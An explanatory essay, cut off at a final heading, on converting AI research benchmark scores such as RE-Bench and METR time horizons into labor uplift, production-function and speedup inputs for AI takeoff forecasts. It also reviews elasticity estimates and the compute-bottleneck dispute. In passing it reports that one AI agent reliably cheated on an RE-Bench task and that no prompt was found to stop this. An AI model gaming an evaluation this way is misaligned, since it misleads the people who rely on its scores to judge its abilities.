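# Translating AI research benchmark scores into the inputs of takeoff models

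## What a benchmark score is asked to tell a takeoff model

A takeoff model is a quantitative forecast of how fast artificial intelligence would improve once AI systems do much of the research that improves them. "Takeoff" means the time between two levels of capability, which forecasters choose differently. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measured it from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His model gave a median of about three years. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, measured it from AI that handles all the coding in AI research to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. Their median was about one year. The two medians do not contradict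 each other because they cover different intervals.

A timelines model forecasts when such an interval will begin. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, uses timelines for the period until AI surpasses human AI researchers and takeoff for the period from then to superintelligence and beyond. In practice the two kinds of model share most of their components, because AI already speeds up some research before anyone would say that takeoff has started. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, combines them in a single simulation.

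All of these models contain a loop in which AI systems do research, the research yields better AI systems, and the better systems do research faster. To run the loop, a forecaster needs numbers for how much AI contributes at each level of capability, which are hard to observe. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, are much easier to obtain, so forecasters have tried to derive three kinds of input from them.

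One input to a takeoff model is a labor-equivalent, the amount of skilled human work that would give the same result as the AI system. A model needs this if it adds AI agents to a human workforce to calculate the size of the combined workforce. Another is a speedup multiplier, the ratio of an activity's pace with AI to its pace without. The last is a milestone date, when AI first reaches some defined ability, such as doing all of a company's coding. Takeoff forecasts often start from such a date.

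### The chain from score to date

A benchmark score is none of these things. Getting from a score to a date takes five steps:

benchmark score → ability on real tasks → labor uplift → software progress → total progress → date

How well a benchmark score predicts ability on real tasks depends on how closely the test resembles the job. Benchmark tasks usually come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that real research has ambiguous objectives, runs for longer, requires coordination across projects and gives messier feedback. A system can excel at benchmark tasks and still need a good deal of supervision when doing real research.

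Labor uplift is the factor by which AI assistance raises workers' output. If a team with AI assistance produces in one week what would otherwise have taken it two, its labor uplift is 2. Coding uplift is the same factor for coding alone, and it is normally larger, since AI helps more with coding than with the rest of a researcher's work. Uplift depends on the AI system's ability, but also on how much of the job the system can do, how long people spend checking its work, and what they do with the time they save, so two companies with the same model could have quite different uplifts.

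Software progress is improvement in the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capable AI. More productive researchers speed it up, but less than proportionally, because testing ideas requires experiments that use scarce chips. An engineer who writes code in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for the training run. A takeoff model's production function, the formula that turns labor and compute into research output, determines how much this reduces the benefit of extra labor.

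Kokotajlo and Lifland call the resulting speedup the AI R&D progress multiplier, and many later numbers refer to their definition. It compares a leading AI company's progress under two conditions. In one, the company uses its AI systems to improve its algorithms; in the other, it may not use AI developed after 2024 for that purpose. If five weeks of work in the restricted condition achieve as much as one week in the unrestricted one, the multiplier is 5. Because the company may not significantly scale up its compute in either condition, the multiplier covers only software progress. The AI Futures Project has since renamed it "AI software R&D uplift", which is easy to confuse with labor uplift, a quantity one step earlier in the chain.

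Total progress also includes the growth of computing power. To put hardware and software on one scale, forecasters use effective compute, which is the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software. In Davidson's illustration, one unit of computation with 2025 software may be equivalent to ten with 2020 software, so a training run of unchanged size would have ten times the effective compute. This scale depends on a measure of capability, because finding that software has become ten times as efficient requires establishing that a new model trained with a tenth of the compute is as capable as the old one. The AI Futures Project acknowledged this in its August 2026 update, adding that training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". Takeoff models therefore rely on benchmarks both as evidence about AI systems and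 to define the unit in which they measure progress.

The last step is to estimate a date by dividing the remaining work by the pace of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that human researchers working without AI help, and with a fixed supply of chips, would need about four years to get from full automation of coding to full automation of research, unless the first AI to fully automate coding could already automate research too. A constant multiplier of 5 would shorten those four years to less than ten months, while a multiplier of 2.5 would shorten them to about nineteen, so any error in the earlier steps directly affects the estimated date.

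### The milestones

These models organise their milestones around two skills, implementing experiments and research taste. Implementing experiments is mostly coding, while research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments, and at learning from the results. A researcher with good taste makes more progress with the same chips because fewer experiments are wasted. Most AI research benchmarks test implementation, so their scores are much more direct evidence about the coding milestones than about the research milestone.

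| Milestone | What the system can do | Speed, numbers and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC), April 2025 | Any coding task in AI research, as well as the company's best engineer | 30 times faster than that engineer, with 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, on 5% of the company's compute |
| Automated coder (AC), December 2025 | All of the company's coding, replacing its entire coding staff | As productive alone as the human coders would be without AI, on 5% of compute |
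| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR), April 2025 | The job of the best human AI researcher | 30 times faster and 30 times as numerous |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR), December 2025 | All AI research, with the taste of the top human researcher; must also qualify as an AC | No thirtyfold requirement; 1% of compute, apart from the coding |

The superhuman coder milestone from AI 2027 describes a huge surplus of coding labor but does not require research taste, so human scientists could still be directing the work. The automated coder, which replaced it as the AI Futures Project's headline milestone, requires less efficiency. In its August 2026 update, the group defined the test as whether the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) makes human researchers unnecessary as well. The 2025 revision dropped the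 SAR requirement of thirtyfold speed and numbers, so SAR dates forecast in April 2025 and in 2026 refer to different events.

### How the number shrinks

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, contains an example of this chain. It considers what AI research might look like when AI systems reach the practical ceiling of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic imagined agents that need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks but can sometimes do hours of work with little human help. They thought such agents might plausibly raise many researchers' productivity by 50%, which might make algorithmic progress 15% faster after allowing for compute bottlenecks. Jurkovic also assumed that algorithms supplied half of all AI progress in 2024.

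If half of progress goes 1.15 times as fast and the other half, which comes from more compute, continues at its usual pace, the total pace is 0.5 × 1.15 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.075. A 50% gain in productivity therefore speeds up AI progress by 7.5%, so a year's worth of progress takes about 340 days. It would take about 243 days in a takeoff model that used the 50% as its speedup.

All three inputs to this calculation are estimates rather than measurements. The 50% is a judgment about what systems with a certain score would be like to work with, and the 15% is a judgment about bottlenecks. Jurkovic's range for the speedup of algorithmic progress at that stage ran from 5% to 60%, which becomes 2.5% to 30% after the same halving. The half is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that software cuts the training compute needed for a given capability about tenfold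 a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. If training compute triples each year, software's share of the growth in effective compute could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%.

Much larger coding speedups also shrink when converted into overall progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times faster, but forecast a progress multiplier of only 5, because waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next would still take time. More recently, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in his own name, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumed that each line of new code was as good as the old and that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and estimated researcher uplift at about 2.8 and the overall speedup of research and development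 at about 1.8.

Forecasters mostly agree on the direction of these adjustments but disagree on their size. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published a few months before Kwa's note, estimated that a fourfold acceleration of labor would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. Kwa reached almost the same speedup from a labor acceleration of only 2.8 times. Two careful forecasters who started from the same labor acceleration would therefore report different speedups, even without any disagreement about benchmarks.

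Shrinkage happens when one part of the work speeds up and the rest does not, which is roughly the case for AI that mainly writes code, but it is not inevitable. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that research taste is different, because a system that picked experiments twice as valuable would double software progress even if each one took as long to code and run as before. If they are right, discounts worked out for coding assistants will be too large for systems with better judgment than the people they work for.

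### Why forecasters start from benchmarks anyway

Despite these problems, benchmarks are an attractive starting point because their results are available early. Researchers can test a new model as soon as it runs, often before anyone has used it for serious work, and other people can repeat the test. Companies already publish many of the results, although Chan and colleagues note that they may leave out the weak ones. A controlled trial of labor uplift is slower and more expensive because someone has to recruit skilled engineers and set comparable work with and without AI, and human performance is harder to reproduce than a model's. Other ways of setting milestone dates are not obviously better. The AI Futures Project found that experts were far from agreement, and judged benchmark trends to be better evidence than the older method of estimating how much computation the human brain performs.

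Still, no score can go directly into a model. A score is in the units of its own benchmark, such as the share of tasks solved or points relative to a reference solution, while a model's parameters are ratios of labor, rates of progress and dates. Raising a score from 40% to 80% does not double anyone's output, and the scoring rule gives no way to work out the actual effect. Most benchmarks also test an AI system working alone, whereas uplift comes from people and AI working together. A takeoff model forecasts how much time remains, but Chan and colleagues conclude that raw scores can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is.

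Some forecasters make the missing steps explicit, so readers can see which one they disagree with. The essay *AIs will greatly change research engineering within AI* asks whether AI that can complete self-contained, eight-hour engineering tasks would bring later milestones much closer. It guesses how much such systems would speed up engineers and how much that speedup would accelerate AI progress, then multiplies the two and finds the combined effect too small to make a big difference.

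Other forecasters have shifted from benchmark results toward coding uplift. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote in the announcement of the AI Futures Model that he would much rather extrapolate coding uplift than benchmark results if someone had measured uplift every six months for the past few years. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project was giving uplift more weight than time horizon, the length of task that AI systems can complete, when forecasting the arrival of the automated coder. It is much clearer how much uplift a company would see once AI could do all of its coding than what time horizon AI would need to do so. The group still saw one advantage in time horizon, its ease of measurement.

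## How the models turn research labor into faster progress

Suppose AI multiplies a company's research labor by four. The company still has the same number of chips, which researchers need to test their ideas. A takeoff model therefore needs a production function to calculate how much faster research goes. It also needs a formula for how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. Both formulas come from economics and contain numbers that nobody has measured well in AI research.

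### Combining labor with compute

The usual production function has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Economists use it to combine workers with machines. In AI research the inputs are labor and the compute available for experiments:

Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of research, K is experiment compute and L is labor, all relative to their starting values, and a is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If compute became 1% cheaper relative to labor, a company that minimized its costs would raise its ratio of compute to labor by about σ percent. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for a shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute caps the pace of research no matter how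 much labor the company adds.

This example gives labor and compute equal weights, quadruples labor and leaves compute unchanged. If the inputs are perfect substitutes, the result is their average, 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs, and the result is 4^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 2. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the result is 1 ÷ (0.5/4 + 0.5/1) = 1.6. With σ still at 0.5, unlimited labor would reduce the labor term to zero and leave 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, so the pace could never more than double. The table applies the same arithmetic to larger amounts of labor.

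| Labor | Perfect substitutes | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 100 times | 50.5 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times | 500.5 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | No ceiling | 32 | 5.7 | 2.0 |

A labor multiplier of 4 gives similar research speeds for any elasticity from σ = 0.5 to Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1). During a takeoff, when AI labor might be a thousand times the human staff's, the same range of elasticities gives speedups from 2x to 32x.

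For small multipliers, the weights matter at least as much as the elasticity. A company that minimizes its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's effect on output, so spending shares can serve as weights. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With that weight on labor, quadrupling labor in the Cobb-Douglas model multiplies output by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, instead of the 2 it gives with a weight of one half.

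### When AI does only part of the work

Research labor consists of many tasks, and AI may speed up only some of them. Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole job. If tasks that took a share f of the original time become s times as fast and the rest stay the same, the whole job becomes 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s) times as fast. Speeding up half the work fourfold makes the job 1.6 times as fast, and doing that half instantly makes it twice as fast. The table shows the same results for σ = 0.5, because the two formulas are the same once shares of time replace the weights. Doing 90% of the work instantly makes the job 10 times as fast, and doing 99% instantly makes it 100 times as fast.

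Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks. Researchers may do more of the tasks that have become faster, for example by writing extra code to save themselves some thinking. To allow for this, Kwa treated code and all other research work as two inputs to a production function. His researcher uplift of 2.8 from an eightfold increase in code matches the Cobb-Douglas result, the square root of 8. Amdahl's law would give 1.8 for the same figures.

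*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives a more general limit. If AI can do a share f of research tasks, and AI labor on those tasks is unlimited, research can go at most (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times as fast as it would with people alone, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks instead of between labor and compute. At σ = 0 this is the same as Amdahl's limit. When half of research tasks are automated, the maximum speedup is 2 at σ = 0, 5.9 at Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61, and 59 at 0.83, the top of his range. The baseline comes from GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation, and such models base their values on how labor and capital substitute for each other in the wider economy. So even if we knew from a benchmark that AI could do half of all research tasks, the maximum speedup would still be uncertain by a factor of about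 thirty.

### Diminishing returns

More research effort speeds up progress less than proportionally, partly because researchers duplicate one another's work. Doubling all of a factory's inputs at least doubles its output, but Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two research teams might produce the same paper, and the second copy would be nearly worthless. Models represent this by raising research effort to a power λ below 1. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the speed of progress. A researcher who thinks four times as fast largely avoids this loss, so "as good as four engineers" and "makes an engineer four times as fast" are different inputs to a takeoff model, even though both are labor figures of 4.

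Progress also slows because ideas get harder to find. Most takeoff models use a version of an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of improvement in software = δ × R^λ × S^(1 − β)

R is research effort, S is the level of software and δ is a constant. Because β is positive, each percentage gain in software takes more effort than the one before. The ratio λ/β, usually written r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software also means more research labor. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, because each improvement adds more than enough labor to offset the greater difficulty of the next, and gradually slows if r is below 1.

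Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Those Tadepalli collects include 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, and only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculated that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared.

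That condition about bottlenecks is demanding. In recent years the leading companies' headcounts and stocks of chips have both roughly tripled each year, so we can't tell from the record how much of the progress came from people alone. A software-only takeoff would multiply labor while the stock of chips stayed fixed, which has not happened before.

### What each model needs from the evidence

Davidson's 2023 model starts from the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do. His best guess was that automating all of them would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20% of them, and the model interpolates between those points. As AI takes over tasks in software and hardware research, it adds to the labor in both, and the model uses equations like Jones's to calculate how much the extra research improves algorithms and chips. Davidson guessed that automating 20% of the cognitive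 tasks in AI research would make that research about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% about 1.8 times. He expected effective compute to grow more than 5-fold a year between 20% and full automation, and possibly 100-fold. A 10,000-fold increase would take almost six years at the slower rate and two years at the faster one.

To use benchmarks in this model, a forecaster has to estimate what share of real research tasks AI can do at a given level of effective compute. A score of 40% means that AI completed 40% of the benchmark's tasks, but the share of a researcher's working week it can handle could be very different.

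Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model starts once AI has fully automated AI research. They assume that 30 AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed, replace each researcher, which multiplies labor by 900. They represent the effect on software progress with a single number, the initial speedup, which they estimate at between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. They chose this range by comparing several rough methods. Surveys of researchers gave speedups of 10, 21 and 28, and a simple economic model gave 15. From AI 2027 they took 5 for a superhuman coder and 417 for a superhuman AI researcher. They then chose a lower median to be conservative, partly because weaker AI systems might already have made the easiest improvements.

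Davidson and Houlden's central value of r after the initial jump is 1.2, within a range from 0.4 to 3.6. With their central values, each of the first software doublings takes only about 3% less time than the one before. The model also lowers r with every doubling to represent software approaching its limits, so progress starts to slow once training efficiency has improved by a few orders of magnitude. Chan and colleagues got their tenfold rise by holding r constant. The acceleration in Davidson and Houlden's central case is much gentler, and most of the gain comes from the initial jump. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Benchmark scores don't enter these results directly and could only help to establish when full automation arrives or how large the initial jump is.

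The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes, separates coding labor, experiment compute and research taste. (The AI Futures Project revised the model again in November 2026.) Coding tasks combine with an elasticity of only about a third, so the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back the rest. The model then takes roughly the square root of total coding labor to allow for duplicated work, and combines the result with experiment compute in a CES function. Finally it multiplies the output by research taste:

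research effort = research taste × experiments completed

Because taste multiplies the whole result, a shortage of chips limits the benefit of coding labor but not of choosing better experiments. If AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, progress can keep accelerating without new chips or further gains in coding. With Lifland's parameters, this happens in 38% of simulations.

The model uses a benchmark trend to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, but the speed of progress after that depends on quantities that coding benchmarks do not measure, such as how good the automated coder's taste is and how quickly taste improves with effective compute. It also depends on how fast research would go with unlimited coding labor. The AI Futures Project's 90% interval for that ceiling runs from 2 to 201 times the ordinary pace. With equal weights, a ceiling of 2 corresponds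 to an elasticity σ of 0.5 and a ceiling of 201 to a σ of about 0.88, so a seemingly small difference in σ produces the whole range.

Tadepalli uses a benchmark result more directly, by converting METR's time horizon into the share of research tasks that AI can do. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. He then uses the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's suite to estimate how research work is spread across short and long tasks. In his baseline, each doubling of the time horizon automates 60% of the work still left to people, and his estimates range from 30% to 73%. METR chose those tasks to test AI systems, so real research may well contain a larger share of very long tasks.

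In Tadepalli's model, acceleration sustains itself only if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough and the AI labor supplied by each chip grows quickly enough. He expresses both conditions as returns to research that must exceed 1, and his baseline estimates are 3.45 for new tasks and 1.07 for AI labor per chip. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability. The model leaves out experiment compute, so it cannot show whether a shortage of chips would stop the acceleration.

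Cunningham and colleagues ask how much research productivity rises with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks into one number. In their model, a self-sustaining acceleration requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1: the returns to research, the gain in research effort per ECI point, and the number of ECI points that come from better algorithms. They set the returns to research at 1 and the number of points from better algorithms at 6.5, so the gain in research effort has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Anthropic employees reported a fourfold uplift after models gained 16 points, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the gain is still below the threshold.

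That conclusion depends heavily on the returns to research. If the returns were 1.89, as estimated for language models, rather than 1, the threshold would fall to about 8% per point, and the reported uplift would just meet it. Measuring the ECI more precisely would not determine which value is right.

### Estimating the elasticity

Among these sources, only Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to directly estimate the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labor. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. The two inputs are probably good substitutes if companies responded by using much more compute per employee, and probably complements if that ratio hardly changed.

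With raw compute as the input, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes. When they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, the estimate dropped to −0.10. Such experiments become more expensive as models grow, so falling chip prices no longer make them cheap. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without more large experiments.

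Choosing between the two versions matters more than refining either. Whitfill and Wu show that with σ below 1, progress can explode only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. In that case, a fixed staff of human researchers could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. With σ above 1, an explosion requires only high enough returns to research.

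The data cannot support a confident choice between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. Any constant fraction would give the same estimates, but if the fraction changed over the decade, both could be wrong, especially the one based on large experiments. They also had to estimate many of the salaries from job postings and similar sources. The substitutes result depends on how the price of compute is calculated, and a different method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 for substitutes. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive.

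### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

Erdil and Barnett argued in a 2025 post for Epoch AI that shortages of compute would soon stop a software-driven acceleration. They said they knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so they used other industries as a guide. In American manufacturing, the elasticity between labor and capital is about 0.7. If the inputs to AI research were complements that strong, they argued, the acceleration would end before software became ten times as efficient.

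Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reconstructs this argument using the CES formula with equal weights. An elasticity of about 0.7 caps software progress at roughly 6 times its current pace. Progress would slow again after approaching the cap because ideas keep getting harder to find. Economic estimates of the elasticity generally imply caps between about 2 and 100 times the current pace.

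Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives several reasons to expect a higher cap in AI research. The industrial estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, whereas a takeoff could change it by several orders of magnitude. These estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter ones. And better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a company with a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments.

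A skeptic could object that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that the compute these require does not fall as the models grow. Forethought answers that the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips over the past decade, so the world could run fewer of these experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence that near-frontier experiments were not the main constraint in the past, but weaker evidence about a takeoff with fixed compute, because the total compute available for smaller experiments grew throughout that decade.

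Forethought's other main argument is that the caps are implausibly low. The note calls a cap below 10 implausible because abundant labor could optimize every part of the training process, stop bad experiments early, and learn more from small ones. The researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were less sure. They thought abundant AI labor might make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, and stressed their uncertainty. The lower half of their range is compatible with Erdil and Barnett's elasticity.

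The two sides disagree less about the initial speedup than about what follows it. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.71, a thousandfold increase in labor still makes software progress almost five times as fast. If half of AI progress comes from software and chip growth continues as before, total progress is about three times as fast. Erdil and Barnett mainly object to the idea that progress would then keep accelerating for long.

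Full automation can also have a lasting effect even when the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose each 1% increase in AI labor eventually makes software 0.5% better. The better software adds another 0.5% of labor, which improves software by a further 0.25%, and so on. The series 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … sums to 2, so the loop doubles the effect of any growth in labor that comes from new chips. This calculation assumes a production function close to Cobb-Douglas. If the inputs are strong complements, the later rounds add less.

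Optimistic forecasts go much further. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* supposes that a company reaching full automation could run the equivalent of 20,000 AI researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a person and about as good as the tenth-best human researcher. Its median forecast is about five years of progress in the first year. Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute increases 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

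### How much precision is worth having

These uncertainties limit the value of a precise benchmark. Suppose one version of a benchmark shows that AI multiplies labor by somewhere between 50 and 200, and a better version narrows this to exactly 100. At an elasticity of 0.71, the estimated pace of research is between 3.5 and 4.3 with the first version and 3.9 with the second. But uncertainty about the elasticity has a larger effect. If the elasticity could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, the pace could be anywhere from 2 to 10, even with the better benchmark.

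In Tadepalli's model, learning the exact growth rate of METR's time horizon would remove almost none of the uncertainty about whether a self-sustaining acceleration occurs, while learning how quickly AI systems are becoming more efficient would remove 45% of it. This result doesn't cover when the acceleration starts, and time horizons remain useful for forecasting dates. But changes to a model's formulas can affect those forecasts more than new data does. When the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 timelines model in December 2025, its median for full coding automation moved about three to five years later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that better modeling of research automation changed the group's views more than new evidence did.

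Benchmarks could contribute more by showing which research tasks AI still cannot do. Under Amdahl's law, the maximum speedup is 10x if AI automates 90% of the work and 100x if it automates 99%. A high average score on tasks that AI already handles well does not help distinguish these cases. To do that, a benchmark would have to include the tasks AI still cannot do, in roughly the proportions in which they occur in research.

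To measure the elasticity itself, Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute and compare the teams' progress. Using AI labor in place of human labor could make the trial cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be rough but would still narrow a range that currently runs from 2 to 201.

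## AI agents compared with human experts on research tasks

A benchmark score can be converted into an equivalent amount of human labor only if skilled people have attempted the same tasks and someone recorded how long they worked. Several of the best-known AI research benchmarks fail one or both of these conditions.

The systems in these tests are agents, each made up of a language model and a scaffold. The scaffold is software that lets the model run commands, edit files and work for hours without human help. Changing the scaffold can alter a score as much as changing the model, so each score applies to the model and scaffold together.

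### RE-Bench

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, has seven tasks that resemble the everyday work of engineers at AI companies, such as writing scripts to train models or making existing code run faster. A scoring function measures how good each solution is rather than marking it right or wrong, and on most tasks the person or agent can run it at any time to check progress. Each score is scaled relative to a reference solution for that task, so researchers can average scores across tasks.

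METR gave its human experts eight hours for each RE-Bench task and told them to get the best score they could. Lifland and Jurkovic, who built one of their forecasts on the benchmark, put the median expert's score at 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. A score of about 1.22 beats 90% of the experts' attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic thought the best human could average about 1.5 in eight hours, and worked out an average ceiling of 1.67 from estimates for the individual tasks.

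The experts started slowly, gaining 0.06 points an hour in the first two hours and 0.09 an hour in the next six. A short test therefore favors AI agents, which start producing code almost immediately. In METR's original comparison, agents outscored people at first and fell behind when both had more time. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) later found the same pattern on different tasks.

METR has also expressed RE-Bench results as percentiles. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, given eight hours per task, did about as well as a 24th-percentile expert given the same time. This ranks the model against METR's group of experts but does not mean the model did 24% of an expert's work. Two experts at very different percentiles might be only an hour or two of work apart.

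For its time-horizon measurements, METR converts RE-Bench scores into passes and failures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) treats each RE-Bench task as eight hours long and sets the pass mark at the mean score of experts who worked for seven to nine hours. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which compiles METR's logs, gives success rates of 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and Opus 4.6 was available by March 2026.

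### Converting a score into expert hours

In early 2025, the highest RE-Bench score was roughly 0.6, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This lies between the median expert's scores after two and eight hours, so a straight line between those two points gives a labor-equivalent:

2 + 6 × (0.60 − 0.12) ÷ (0.66 − 0.12) ≈ 7.3 hours

The choice of a straight line makes little difference. If experts' scores rose with the logarithm of time instead, the answer would be 6.9 hours. An error of 0.05 in the agent's score would change the answer by a little over half an hour.

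The agent's average score matched what a median expert would reach in about 7.3 hours, but this doesn't show that it could do any given seven-hour task. An agent that scored 1.5 on two tasks and zero on three others would also average 0.6, but it would save no labor on those three.

The calculation also stops working soon after this point. METR's experts worked for only eight hours, so there is no human score to compare with once an agent passes 0.66. If the line is extended, a median expert would need about 17 hours to score 1.5, while Lifland and Jurkovic thought the best human could do it in eight. A 97% pass rate has the same limitation. It shows that Claude Opus 4.6 almost always did at least as well as experts do in a working day, but an expert might need one more hour or several more weeks to match its work.

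### Why 7.3 hours is probably too high

Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 0.6 with best-of-K sampling, in which an agent attempts a task several times and keeps the highest-scoring attempt, whereas the experts' medians are for single attempts. Keeping the best of several attempts makes a large difference even when skill is unchanged. The better of two attempts typically lands at the 71st percentile of single attempts, and the best of eight at the 92nd. Jurkovic estimated that best-of-K sampling added as much to RE-Bench scores as four to eight months of AI progress.

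A company could also legitimately run an agent several times and keep the best attempt, since that is much easier than hiring several engineers. But it would need a reliable way to tell which attempt is best. RE-Bench provides a scoring function for this, whereas in real AI research, comparing eight ideas may take eight training runs on scarce chips.

The agents also had 16 hours per task, twice as long as the experts. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet used all of it, it produced 7.3 expert hours of work at a rate of about 0.46 expert hours per hour. The 0.46 figure is the right input for a takeoff model that multiplies the number of running agents by their speed. The lower speed may not matter much to a company if agents are cheap enough, but then the relevant comparison is cost rather than duration.

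Agents also ran the scoring function far more often. In METR's 2024 tests, the agents ran it 25.3 or 36.8 times an hour, depending on the agent, while human experts ran it 3.4 times an hour. Over eight hours, that is about 27 runs for a person and between 200 and 300 for an agent. The FutureSearch forecasters who contributed to Lifland and Jurkovic's report noted that a substantial part of the agents' performance came from adjusting the starting solution's parameters, which depends heavily on frequent scoring. These counts come from agents older than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its rate may have been different.

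This method works well when each check is quick and uses almost no compute. It would save much less labor on a project where each check is an experiment that occupies hundreds of chips for a day. The 7.3 hours therefore apply at best to tasks where feedback is accurate and takes little time or compute, and later forecasts have to account for other work separately.

Lifland and Jurkovic also excluded two of the seven tasks from the score. An agent with several attempts could succeed at one by luck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on the other, and METR had not found a prompt that prevented this. Both exclusions are reasonable, but an average over five tasks depends heavily on each task.

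The experts' access to AI tools creates a bias in the opposite direction. METR thinks the tools may have raised their scores, so experts working without AI might have needed more than 7.3 hours. How to treat this bias depends on the takeoff model. Kokotajlo and Lifland's progress multiplier compares a company with one that may still use AI from 2024, so experts with 2024 tools are close to the right baseline for it.

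Together, these problems make 7.3 hours look more like an upper estimate than a central one. Correcting it would require experts' scores from 16 hours of work or the agent's score from a single eight-hour attempt, and the published medians include neither.

### Medals in machine-learning competitions

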